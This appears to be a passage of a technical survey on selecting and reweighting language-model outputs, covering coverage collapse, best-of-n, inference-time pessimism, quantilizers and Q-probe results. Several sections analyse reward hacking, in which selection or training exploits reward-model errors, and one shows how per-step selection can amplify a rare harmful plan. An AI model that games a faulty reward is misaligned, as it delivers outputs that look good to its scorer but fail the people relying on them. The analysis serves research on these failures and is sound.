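But the gains can go to the wrong output. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single prompt. The best answer has a reward of 1 and a base probability of 1/16. A second answer has a reward of 0.8 and a base probability of 1/3, and 100 worthless answers share the rest. In its exact form, without sampling noise, REINFORCE first changes each answer's logit (its score before the probabilities are made to add up to 1) by the learning rate times

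π(a) · (r(a) − average reward)

The average reward starts at 0.329. The best answer is further above this average than the second answer is, but the second answer is over five times as likely, so its logit rises almost four times as much. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward rises to 0.356, but the probability of the best answer falls from 6.25% to 6.16%.

This continues as the second answer gains most of the probability. The average reward approaches 0.8 and stays there for a long time, because the best answer has become so unlikely that the formula barely changes its logit. In the run that Huang and colleagues report, the average reward first reached 0.99 at step 7,364.

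They call this coverage collapse, and prove that it can be exponentially bad. In the proof's example, the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6 under the base policy, and the second answer has a reward of 1 − 3ε and a probability of 1/3. The base policy has good coverage (C = 6), but before REINFORCE can settle within ε of the best possible reward, it must pass through a policy that gives the best answer a probability of only e^(−1/(4√ε)), up to a constant factor. The number of training steps also grows exponentially. At ε = 0.0001, the constants in the proof put the best answer's probability below one in ten billion at that point in training. Given the true rewards, best-of-17 on the untrained base policy would return the best answer 95% of the time.

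The theorem holds for exact gradients, any learning rate up to 1/5, and any strength of KL penalty towards the base policy. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the base policy, but it also limits how much the policy can improve, so it has to be weak for the policy to end up near the best reward. A weak penalty has little effect until most of the coverage is gone.

However, the collapse in this construction reduces the reward very little. At ε = 0.0001 the second answer has a reward of 0.9997, so a policy stuck on it loses only 0.0003, and the exponential delay is only in gaining that remainder. In the example with a gap of 0.2, the loss is substantial while it lasts, but the delay was only thousands of steps. The collapse is a bigger problem for someone who later samples many outputs from the trained model, hoping to find the best one.

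Coverage cannot fall in quite this way when rewards are pass-or-fail, as they usually are for mathematics and code. With one prompt, exact gradients and no penalty, every correct answer is above the average reward and every wrong one is below it. Each step then raises the logits of all the correct answers and lowers those of all the wrong ones, so the total probability of a correct answer can only rise. Real training estimates its gradients from a few samples and uses the same weights for all prompts. Either of these could still reduce coverage, but the theorem excludes both by design.

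### Resetting the reference policy

Huang and colleagues analyse the remedy of moving the reference policy, the one from which the KL penalty measures distance. Training proceeds in rounds, each starting with the latest policy as the new reference. The penalty can then be strong, because each round has to make only a small improvement.

Each round's target is the tilted distribution, with the latest policy in place of the base policy. The factor exp(r/β) is largest for the best answer, so if the policy reaches this target, the best answer becomes more likely relative to every other answer. After t rounds that reach their targets exactly, the policy is proportional to p0(a) · exp(t·r(a)/β). Perfect training with resets therefore gives the same distribution after t rounds as perfect reweighting of the original base policy at a temperature of β/t.

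In the example with the gap of 0.2, Huang and colleagues used resets with β of about 1.28, a penalty about 30 times as strong as in the run without resets. By the formula, the best answer overtakes the second after 11 exact rounds, and the average reward reaches 0.99 during the 30th. Their run took 100 gradient steps per round and reached 0.99 at step 2,911, which is in the 30th round, as predicted. With resets every 10 steps, it took only 520 steps, although each round ended further from its target.

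In the general case, if every round comes close enough to its target, the shortfall after T rounds is provably at most β · log(2C)/T. For most prompts, every policy along the way gives the best outputs at least half the probability that the base policy gave them.

These guarantees still depend on the base policy's coverage, because resets preserve that coverage but don't add to it. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of C, but each round has to be more accurate when C is larger. For the simplified version of PPO, the bound on the total number of training samples grows roughly in proportion to C/ε³, so if good outputs are a hundred times rarer, the guarantee requires about a hundred times as many samples.

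The full guarantees are also limited to a much simpler kind of model than the ones in use. Training changes only one layer of weights on top of fixed internal features, and the true reward is a linear function of those features. Each task is a single response with an exact reward. Fine-tuning a real network changes the features too. Huang and colleagues leave that case and tasks with many steps to future work.

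Practice gives some support for resetting the reference policy but doesn't show that resets are essential. The training recipes for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 update the reference policy, and ProRL introduced resets after finding that the KL penalty towards a fixed reference could dominate the training objective. But DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero trained successful reasoning models without a KL penalty.

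### Whether training reaches new problems

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), such as passing tests or matching a known answer, teaches models to solve problems that the base policy could not. Yue and others found that RLVR often raises the success rate of a single sample but lowers pass@n at large n. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation close to the theory above: without outside exploration, RLVR mainly reweights what the model already samples. It can exploit or preserve the base policy's probability of a correct approach, or collapse that probability by concentrating on a wrong approach based on too few samples.

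*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) complicates this account by tracking individual problems. During ordinary training, the model began to solve some problems within 256 attempts that it had previously failed, but it stopped solving others. As training went on, the losses increasingly offset the gains, so the number of solved problems can fall even while the model learns to solve new ones. When the experimenters restricted training updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Updates on problems with more successes could lower pass@256.

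Failing at either threshold does not show that the base policy cannot solve the problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time. With p = 0.001, all 256 fail 77% of the time. A problem that moves from unsolved to solved at 256 samples may have gone from p = 0.001 to p = 0.01, which is a large practical improvement but not a new ability in the strictest sense.

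*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines that strict sense. Training expands an agent's capabilities if the trained agent can solve at least one problem that the base agent could not solve with any number of samples, given the same number of interactions with the environment. If both can solve a problem but the trained agent does so more often, training has only improved efficiency. This distinction is hard to apply because language models give every token a probability above zero. Unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, a base policy with unlimited samples would eventually write any solution that fits within its output limit. Experiments can only compare success at a finite n, and the difference between p = 10^−12 and p = 0 has no practical importance for anyone paying for samples.

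The clearest way past the limit is to bring in outputs from another source. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that first uses repeated sampling to find problems near the edge of what the model can solve. A teacher then gives a little guidance, enough for some attempts to succeed, and reinforcement learning makes the new approach reliable. In tests, the method expanded the range of problems the model could solve. A hint in the prompt could similarly help a selector by raising p.

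## What happens when the value estimate is wrong

Learned value functions make errors, and picking the highest score favours candidates whose scores are too high.

Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and a scorer adds a random error to each one's score, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The candidate with the largest error wins, and its score is too high by 1.54 on average. With 100 candidates, the average error of the winner rises to 2.51. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

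An inflated score is not harmful in itself. Suppose the candidates' true qualities follow the same normal distribution as the errors and are independent of them. The top scorer among ten has an average score of 2.18 and an average true quality of 1.09, where 0 is the quality of an average candidate. Half of its advantage in score reflects true quality, because quality accounts for half of the variance in scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the general rule for normal distributions. Under these assumptions, the top scorer's average true quality keeps rising with n.

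Selection can become harmful when the value function greatly overestimates rare outputs. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and score 1, another 49% are wrong and score 0, and the last 1% are wrong but score 2. Best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the candidates include a correct one and none of the overrated ones, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ.

| n | Candidate recall | Selection accuracy | Success |
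|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 94.2% | 92.8% |
| 48 | nearly 100% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Success peaks at six candidates. Beyond that, extra samples barely improve recall, and each one is another chance to draw an answer that the value function overrates. Researchers call the resulting fall in true performance over-optimisation or reward hacking.

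### How much best-of-n can lose

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) measures a scorer's error on a prompt by ε², the average squared difference between estimated and true reward over the base policy's outputs. In the example above, ε² is 0.01 · 2² = 0.04, so ε is 0.2. Fitting a reward model to samples from the base policy reduces this kind of error. But ε² gives little weight to rare outputs, which best-of-n reaches as n grows.

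Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. The average squared error over the selected outputs is therefore at most nε², and their average error is at most √n · ε. The √n · ε term is the part that grows with n in the previous section's bound on best-of-n.

Huang and colleagues also prove that, for any n above a small constant, there is a problem on which best-of-n falls short of a better policy by about √n · ε, up to logarithmic factors. This can happen when all the error is on outputs with a total probability of 1/n. Suppose n is 100, and 99% of outputs have a true reward of 0.5 and an accurate score, while 1% have a true reward of 0 but score slightly above 0.5. Then ε is 0.05, but best-of-100 returns one of the bad outputs 63% of the time and loses 0.32 on average, over six times ε.

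This is a worst case because the errors are concentrated on outputs that will appear among the 100 samples. If the same total error were spread evenly over all outputs, best-of-100 would lose much less.

Tuning n limits the damage, but on some problems even the best n gives a loss of about ε^(2/3), while a better algorithm would lose about ε. If ε is 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. This happens because n must be large enough to find good outputs but small enough to avoid the scorer's worst errors.

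### Inference-time pessimism

The algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, gives the second job to a separate parameter, β:

1. The program draws n outputs from the base policy and scores them.
2. It finds the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over those outputs is 1. This expression is an output's weight.
3. It goes through n outputs and keeps each one with a probability equal to its weight divided by M, where M = (R_max − λ)/β and R_max is the highest possible score. It returns the first output that it keeps.
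4. If it keeps none, it returns one further sample from the base policy.

The theory uses fresh samples in step 3, but the experiments reuse those from step 1.

The weights increase linearly with the score, whereas exp(score/β) increases exponentially. They come from replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (π/p0 − 1)² over the base policy's outputs. Squaring makes this penalty especially large for large increases in an output's probability.

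In the example with overrated answers, setting β to 0.52 gives λ = 0 and M = 3.85. The program then never keeps an answer that scores 0, keeps a correct answer half the time, and always keeps an overrated one. It returns a correct answer 96% of the time, after about four draws on average, and a larger n does not reduce this accuracy. Best-of-n reaches 93% at its best n. Exponential reweighting reaches 78% at its best β in the limit of many candidates.

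| Rule, with its best setting | Correct | Overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-6 | 92.8% | 5.9% |
| Exponential reweighting, many candidates (β = 0.51) | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| Inference-time pessimism (β = 0.52) | 96.2% | 3.8% |

Finding these settings requires knowing which answers are correct. The pessimistic rule can also miss the best answers. If the 1% of answers with the top score had really been the best, the rule would still have returned them only 3.8% of the time.

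The general guarantee has three terms. Let C be the average, over the better policy's outputs, of how many times likelier they are under that policy than under the base policy. Once n is somewhat larger than R_max/β, the shortfall is at most a constant times

√C · ε + β · C + ε²/β

The second term is the performance lost to too much caution, and the third is the performance lost to too little. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √C · ε. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm that uses only samples and scores can do better in general, except by a constant factor. Increasing n does not weaken the guarantee, although performance that starts above the guaranteed level can still fall towards it. In practice C and ε are unknown, so someone has to tune β on graded examples.

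The experiments tested small models from 2023 and 2024 on mathematics and science questions. With Phi-3-Mini as the base policy and OASST, a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K by 5.6% relative to the base policy. The pessimistic algorithm raised accuracy by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With ArmoRM, a stronger 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 12.4%.

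Across three benchmarks and four reward models, pessimism had a higher average than best-of-n in eight of twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because pessimism used its best β while best-of-n used a fixed n of 8,192. Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong grading narrowed the gap. In their theory, best-of-n has a nearly optimal guarantee under such grading if n is well chosen.

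### Measured curves of true and estimated reward

Measuring over-optimisation requires many true grades, and human grades are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. It labelled pairs of responses, and they used those labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-series models against the smaller reward models and measured the results with the large one.

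For best-of-n, the true reward gained over the base policy followed the formula

gain = d · (a − b · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Its predictions held.

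For reinforcement learning, the formula was d · (a − b · log d). Training moved the model much further from the base policy than best-of-n did, both before the true reward peaked and before it fell, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against estimated reward instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

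Larger reward models and more training data raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger base policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theoretical model, rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A policy with a divergence of K nats can then gain at most

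σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the base policy cannot raise this ceiling. Best-of-n has a divergence of about log n, so more comparisons justify a larger n. But the ceiling rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%.

The experiments to test this used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, smaller Qwen3 models as the estimates, and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. A linear fit in √log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak reward. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about equally well, so those runs don't show which form is correct. Neither this study nor Gao and colleagues' used human judgements as the true reward, and a large reward model may share some errors with the small ones trained on its labels.

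### Combining scorers and penalising unusual outputs

If reward models make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of those errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this with T5 language models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. All 25 resulting reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data. Yet two models pretrained with different seeds gave their highest scores to different candidates, out of 16, more than half the time.

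On a task of summarising Reddit posts, summaries chosen by best-of-n with a single reward model beat the base policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when the models shared their pretraining and to 90% when they were pretrained separately.

Averaging an ensemble's estimates cannot remove an error that all its members share. When Eisenstein and colleagues used an ensemble to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, the share of its answers that contained lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. When they used an ensemble for summaries, the summaries doubled in length. The members agreed on these outputs, so lowering scores when members disagree would not have helped. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that models trained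 on the same data can extrapolate in the same wrong direction on outputs far from that data.

Another approach penalises unusual outputs directly. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network on ordinary responses from the base policy to predict the activations in one of the reward model's inner layers. The network predicts poorly on responses unlike those, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from the reward model's score and choose the candidate with the highest adjusted score.

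With Llama-3.2-3B as the base policy and OASST as the reward model, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% on GSM8K and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. Yu and colleagues argue that the χ² method is too conservative because it penalises all departures from the base policy, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

The results also show how poor this reward model was. Ignoring its score and choosing the candidate with the smallest penalty gave 80.3% on GSM8K at n = 512, almost as good as combining the two. On the harder reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model alone fell to 1.7%, the combination to 11.0%, and the penalty alone only to 22.1%. The penalty may help less with a better reward model, and because it penalizes unusual responses, it could discard a correct but unconventional solution.

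### Choosing n from data

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as n grows, the true reward of best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. If performance rises and then falls, this would make the peak easy to find. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point using samples with both estimated and true rewards. It can also tune β in reweighting with a fixed n.

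The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad, because average true reward can change direction more than once as n grows. Suppose the top 1% of outputs by score are correct, the next 19% wrong, the next 30% correct and the bottom half wrong. Best-of-n then succeeds 31% of the time at n = 1, 42% at n = 3, 18% at n = 14 and 63% at n = 100, so its success rate rises, falls and rises again. Average true reward does change direction at most once if true reward, plotted against the score, changes direction at most once. Without that condition, a search that stops at the first decline can miss a better n.

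Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates (one plus a Poisson variable) and returns the one with the highest score. When scores are uniformly distributed, it nearly matches the exponentially tilted distribution. At equal average score, its divergence from the base policy is at most 0.007 nats higher than that distribution's. It needs only one parameter to do this, whereas reweighting needs both n and β.

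Tuning any of these parameters requires a reliable estimate of true performance. The obvious method is to train a model to predict the true reward and average its predictions over the outputs that best-of-n selects. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this estimate can be badly wrong. In a synthetic task, eight bad actions had a total probability of 4%, and both the selector and the reward predictor overrated them. On a reward between 0 and 1, the estimate was off by 0.049 at n = 8 and by 0.369 at n = 256, and its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value in 300 repetitions. On GSM8K at n = 256, the errors were smaller, between 1.3 and 9.7 percentage points, but the intervals still never contained the true value.

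The corrected estimator needs one graded answer per prompt. It multiplies the prediction error on that answer by the ratio of the answer's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the base policy. It then adds the average of these products to the naive estimate. If duplicates are rare, the ratio is n · Fⁿ⁻¹, where F is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the graded one. F can be estimated by drawing and scoring more answers, without the model's probabilities.

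In the synthetic task, the correction reduced the error to 0.003 or less. But it becomes less reliable as n grows, because fewer of the graded answers have much effect on the result. At n = 256, an answer at the 99th percentile is weighted by a factor of about 20, and one at the 90th by almost zero. At that n, the 3,973 graded answers on GSM8K carried about as much information as 25, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time.

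Schweisthal and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the number of samples n with the highest lower confidence bound on its improvement over a single sample, and using n = 1 if no bound is above zero. With enough data, this rule should do worse than the base policy at most 5% of the time. In two of the GSM8K settings with OASST as the scorer, it did worse in 12% and 14% of repetitions.

### Errors that build up from step to step

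When a value function guides every step of an output, small errors can accumulate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples in which a program weights each next action by the base policy's probability times an estimated value.

The first task is to write a string of the letters a, b and c that contains no c. The base policy writes each letter a third of the time, so the correct method writes a and b equally often. Suppose the estimated value is exact except that it is 10% too high whenever the last letter is a. The program then writes a 52.4% of the time. Over 100 letters, the resulting distribution is still close to the correct one, with a total variation distance of about 0.19 (0 means identical and 1 means no overlap). Over 10,000 letters, the distance is about 0.98. Every string is still valid, so the error doesn't affect a user who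 needs just one valid string.

In the second example, the error lowers the reward itself. The reward is the share of 1s in a string of binary digits, and the correct method writes 1 about 73% of the time. Suppose the value estimate lags one step behind, so that the estimate for each partial string is the true value of the string without its last digit. This estimate is always within a factor of two of the true value, but it is the same whether the next digit is 0 or 1, so it doesn't help choose between them. The program therefore writes 1 only half the time, as the base policy does.

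The late estimate contains information about the previous digit, which a program could use if it could go back. VGB, an algorithm by Rohatgi and colleagues, allows this. It treats partial outputs as the branching points of a tree and moves among them at random. At each step, it can add an action, with probability proportional to the base policy's probability for that action times the estimated value of the longer text. It can also delete the last action, with probability proportional to the estimated value of the current text. Sometimes it stays where it is.

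Errors in the intermediate values do not change VGB's target distribution. An inflated value makes VGB enter a partial output more often but also makes it more likely to backtrack from there. Over a long run, the time spent at each complete output is proportional to the base policy's probability times exp(reward/β), provided that complete outputs are scored with their true reward. Sequential Monte Carlo is similarly robust to these errors, but it needs many trajectories at once instead of one long walk. For outputs with H actions and exact values, VGB's walk spends only 1/(2H) of its time at complete outputs, or 1/200 when H is 100.

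Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of value errors, VGB's accuracy does not degrade as outputs get longer. In tests on balanced brackets and Python test cases, VGB matched the target distribution better than simpler step-by-step samplers on several measures.

The size of the action set affects how much computation each step takes. For ordinary step-by-step sampling without backtracking, scoring every possible action takes about H times the number of actions in evaluations. When that is too many, the program has to sample actions from the base policy and reject some. With exact values, the number of evaluations is then about H times the largest factor by which the target distribution raises any action's probability, regardless of how many actions exist.

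### A limit on the harm that selection can do

The base policy limits both the harm and the benefit a selector can produce. If each sample is bad with probability b, the probability that at least one of n samples is bad is at most n · b. The selector can return only one of these samples, so the same bound applies to its output, even if it picks a bad output whenever there is one. For example, if the base policy writes dangerous instructions in one of every million responses to some prompt, choosing among 48 candidates can raise the rate to at most 48 in a million. Fine-tuning has no such limit, because training on a faulty reward can make a rare output the usual one.

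In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a selection rule with the same kind of limit. It ranks the base policy's outputs by score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability mass, and samples from it in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. A program can approximate the rule by drawing many candidates from the base policy and picking one at random from the top-scoring fraction q.

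In the example with 1% overrated answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.51 returns a correct answer 98% of the time, because its top fraction consists of all the correct answers and the overrated ones. With q = 1/48, it has the same limit as best-of-48 but returns an overrated answer 48% of the time, compared with 38%. A quantilizer reaches the highest average score possible under its limit, so it is no safer than best-of-n at the same limit if the scores are wrong. Its advantage is that q does not depend on the number of samples, so drawing more candidates does not weaken the protection.

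The limit is useful only if the base policy rarely produces bad outputs. If 5% of its outputs are bad, the limit for 20 candidates is 100%. The limit also holds only if all the candidates come from the unmodified base policy. If a program revises candidates to raise their scores, the original value of b no longer applies.

The protection is weakest for long sequences of actions. If an agent chooses among n candidates at each of T steps, a particular sequence can become up to nᵀ times as likely. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten specific kinds of action, each of which the base policy proposes 10% of the time. Without selection, the agent completes the plan once in ten billion attempts. If the agent samples ten candidates at each step and a faulty value function ranks the required action highest, the agent takes that action 65% of the time and completes the plan in 1.4% of attempts. Choosing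 once among n complete trajectories restores the n-fold limit, but the agent must then be able to run all n, for example in a simulation, before any has real consequences.

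## Experiments that choose among whole completions

The simplest tests of reweighting choose among finished answers. Q-probe, the linear scorer from the example at the start, is a useful case because Li and colleagues reported pass@n alongside the scorer's success rate, which lets us separate the two causes of failure.

### How Q-probe learns to score programs

The main base policy was Code-LLaMA-7B, a coding model from 2023. It wrote 200 programs for each of 464 short Python problems from the training set of the MBPP benchmark. Rewards were pass-or-fail. The embedding φ(x, a) of problem x and program a came from the model's 26th layer, and the score is

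Q(x, a) = w · φ(x, a)

where w is the list of 4,096 weights that training adjusts. Each new problem got n = 48 candidates, with β at 0.1.

Li and colleagues compared three losses, the quantities that training minimises. With r for the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), they are:

- Squared error: the average of (Q − r)²
- Cross-entropy: the average of −r · log σ(Q) − (1 − r) · log(1 − σ(Q))
- Importance-weighted policy gradient: the average of −r(a₁) · exp(Q(a₁)/β) / Σ exp(Q(aᵢ)/β), where the sum runs over a group of samples a₁, a₂, … for the same problem

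The squared-error and cross-entropy losses train the probe to predict whether each program passes. The fraction in the policy-gradient loss is the probability that reweighting picks a₁ from its group, which contained ten programs in training. Since any program in the group could be a₁, the average loss equals minus the expected reward of the chosen program, divided by the group size. Minimising this loss therefore directly maximises that expected reward.

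Suppose the model passes 90% of the time on half of the training problems and 10% of the time on the other half. A probe that recognises only the type of problem, and always outputs 0.9 or 0.1, cuts the squared error from 0.25 to 0.09. But it gives all 48 programs for a problem the same score, so it is useless for choosing among them. Recognising the type of problem does not lower the policy-gradient loss, because adding a constant to every score for one problem leaves the choice unchanged.

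The trained probes behaved accordingly. Probes trained with squared error or cross-entropy gave average scores that rose more steeply with the model's pass rate on a problem than those trained with the policy-gradient loss, which suggests that they used more of their 4,096 weights to tell hard problems from easy ones. Their success on test problems also fell slightly as n grew, which is mild over-optimisation, while success with the policy-gradient loss kept rising, though more and more slowly.

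### Results on code and mathematics

The table gives success rates on 500 MBPP test problems and on the 164 problems of HumanEval, a similar benchmark that the probes were not trained on.

| Method, all with Code-LLaMA-7B | Samples per answer | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single sample | 1 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Greedy decoding (always the likeliest token) | 1 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 1 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
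| Supervised fine-tuning on passing programs | 1 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Same model, prompted to judge its own programs | 48 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned reward model | 48 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Q-probe, squared error | 48 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Q-probe, cross-entropy | 48 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Q-probe, policy gradient | 48 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Q-probe, policy gradient, plus five examples | 48 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Perfect judge (pass@48) | 48 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

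The probe raised success on MBPP from 0.29 with random sampling to 0.46. Greedy decoding reaches 0.38 with a single output and no training, so about half of the probe's gain only makes up for sampling at random. Training on only 50 problems was enough for the probe to reach 0.40.

On GSM8K, with 7,473 training problems, the same model improved from 0.25 to 0.45 with the policy-gradient loss, to 0.43 with cross-entropy, and to 0.36 with squared error. Pass@48 was 0.80.

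With GPT-3.5 as the base policy and embeddings from the open model CodeLlama-70B, success on MBPP rose from 0.65 to 0.69, while pass@48 was 0.80. On HumanEval, the cross-entropy probe reached 0.64, but the policy-gradient probe reached 0.58, slightly below greedy decoding at 0.59. The policy-gradient loss is therefore not always the best. A linear probe on OpenAI's embeddings, which OpenAI probably designed for search, gave almost no gain.

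### How much of the available gain the probe captured

The share of the available gain is how far a selector gets from the single-sample success rate, which a random pick would match, towards pass@n:

share = (success with selection − single-sample success) / (pass@n − single-sample success)

| Task and base policy | Single sample | Q-probe | Pass@48 | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, Code-LLaMA-7B | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 36% |
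| GSM8K, Code-LLaMA-7B | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 36% |
| HumanEval, Code-LLaMA-7B | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 19% |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 27% |

All four rows use the policy-gradient probe. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the remaining difference, pass@n minus the success rate, the generation-verification gap.

Most of Q-probe's failures were selection errors. It returned a failing program for 54% of MBPP problems. For 24% of problems, none of the 48 candidates passed, and for the other 30%, at least one passed but the selector chose one that failed. On GSM8K, the corresponding figures were 20% and 35%. More samples could have helped only on problems with no correct candidate.

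However, pass@48 is a demanding standard. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, a set of 48 programs contains a passing one 62% of the time, but usually only one or two. Suppose there is exactly one, and each of the 47 failing programs independently has a 5% chance of outscoring it. The scorer is then right in 95% of comparisons but ranks the passing program first only 9% of the time. Pass@n also counts correct numerical answers that the model reached by faulty reasoning, which a scorer that evaluates reasoning well might reject. With β = 0.1, the selector sometimes passes over the highest-scored candidate by chance, so not every miss is a scoring error.

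### Results on human preferences

Li and colleagues also trained a probe on people's choices between pairs of responses. The loss was −log σ(Q(preferred) − Q(rejected)), which compares responses to the same prompt, as the policy-gradient loss does. For each prompt, they sampled 48 responses from LLaMA-7B after supervised fine-tuning and selected the one the probe scored highest. GPT-4 then judged whether this response was better than the one people had preferred in the dataset.

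The base policy won 37.9% of these comparisons, and the probe raised this to 50.1%. Training the model's weights on the same kind of data gave 45.0% with DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, and 51.5% with KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. Adding a probe to the KTO model raised its win rate to 55.0%. This gain of 3.5 points is smaller than the gain of about 12 points over the base policy, so the probe and KTO seem to capture partly the same improvement. Most of the probe's gain came from the first five candidates.

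Pass@48 here was 91.6%, so the probe achieved 23% of the possible gain. But this ceiling is probably too high, because GPT-4's judgements are noisy and a perfect selector would pick any response that GPT-4 wrongly favoured. If all 48 responses were worse than the reference, and GPT-4 wrongly favoured each with an independent probability of 5%, at least one would win 91.5% of the time.

### What the comparison with fine-tuning shows

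On MBPP, Q-probe scored 0.46 and supervised fine-tuning scored 0.42, but the comparison favours the probe in several ways. Fine-tuning had only 464 problems to learn from. It imitated passing programs, whereas the probe also learned from failing ones. Fine-tuning also used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Putting five solved examples in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning, which suggests that this fine-tuning learned little from its data. The code experiments included no reinforcement learning.

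The fine-tuned model also wrote one program per problem, while the probe chose among 48. An equal comparison would give the fine-tuned model 48 samples and its own probe. The result for KTO plus a probe suggests that combining the two methods would beat either alone.

The lead is also small given how few problems were tested. Each success rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points on MBPP's 500 problems and about 3.7 on HumanEval's 164. The four-point lead on MBPP is suggestive, but the two-point lead on HumanEval could easily be chance. The experiment does show that a scorer with about four thousand weights can rival a light fine-tune of a small 2023 model when training data is scarce and sampling takes little compute.

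### Later scorers that read hidden states

A later paper, *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also scores answers from the model's hidden states (the outputs of its inner layers), but uses all the layers at every token. For each token, a linear function computes a reward and a weight, and the answer's score is the weighted average of the rewards. The scorer, SWIFT, has about 180,000 to 300,000 parameters and is trained on eight answers to each of 6,000 problems.

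With Llama-3.1-8B (2024) on the MATH benchmark, SWIFT raised accuracy from 47.2% for a single sample to 62.6% at n = 64. The best of six ready-made reward models, each with at least 6.7 billion parameters, reached 53.4%. A version of SWIFT that used only the model's scores for possible next tokens, which some hosted models provide, averaged 52.8% on MATH across three base policies and three values of n, compared with 57.5% for the full version. Guo and colleagues compare scorers with one another but not with pass@n, so the share of the possible gain that SWIFT achieves is unknown.

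Part of SWIFT's advantage comes from training on the base policy's own answers. On AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, Ministral-8B was right 56.6% of the time with one sample. Selecting among its samples with the off-the-shelf reward model Eurus-7B lowered accuracy to 48.4% at n = 4 and 27.2% at n = 64. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Eurus-7B on Ministral's answers, accuracy at n = 64 rose to 71.0%, compared with 78.0% for SWIFT. Selecting with a scorer that works well on other models' outputs can therefore be less accurate than taking a single sample from a new base policy.

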